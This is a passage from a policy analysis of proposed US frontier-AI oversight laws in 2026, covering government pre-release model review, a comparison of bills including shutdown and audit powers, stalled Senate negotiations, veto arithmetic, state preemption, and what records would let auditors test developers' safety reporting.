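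If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, but it means the government needs enough reviewers to keep up. If developers submitted six models a month and the NSA could review only four, two a month could reach the public without a completed review. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This objection is fair for many private auditors but weaker for the research centres that Liu proposes, which already do classified work.

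Other proposals rely less on the NSA:

| Proposal | Main requirements | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, safety assessments, incident reports | Commerce could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
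| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST to test and verify models | Not described in the summary |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST standards, audits before release, reports of dangerous cyber capabilities | Not described in the summary |

The summaries come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for Cantwell, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would also license the independent organisations that assess developers.

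In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Department could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send its own auditors. The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Companies could then challenge the decision before a judge, which would address one of the main complaints about the export order. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

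Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump has said that existing powers are enough. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Based on the majorities reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member voted and every Democrat supported the override.

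The parties also disagree about state laws. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was revising it to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

### What would settle it

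Participation records would be the easiest evidence to collect. For each major release, the government could publish whether it had reviewed the model, how many days it had access, and whether it recommended any change. It could also publish the number of developers that declined, all without revealing any test questions.

Congress may try to get such records itself, since Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But on 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold what officials consider privileged. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) warns that contractors could risk contempt of Congress if they obey the order, and could risk losing their contracts if they don't.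 An AI developer with a federal contract could face the same choice if a committee asked about its dealings with the NSA.

To compare voluntary and compulsory reporting, auditors would need to know when each incident happened, when the developer noticed it, when the developer told the victim and when the public found out. They should check the developer's account of when it noticed against its logs, because a company can make its response look faster by claiming to have noticed later than it did. New York's 72-hour reporting rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, so auditors could compare the same companies before and after that date.

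Finally, somebody needs to record a developer's plans before the government tests its model. If the developer filed its launch date, list of partners and safeguards with an auditor in advance, the auditor could see what changed after the test and ask why.
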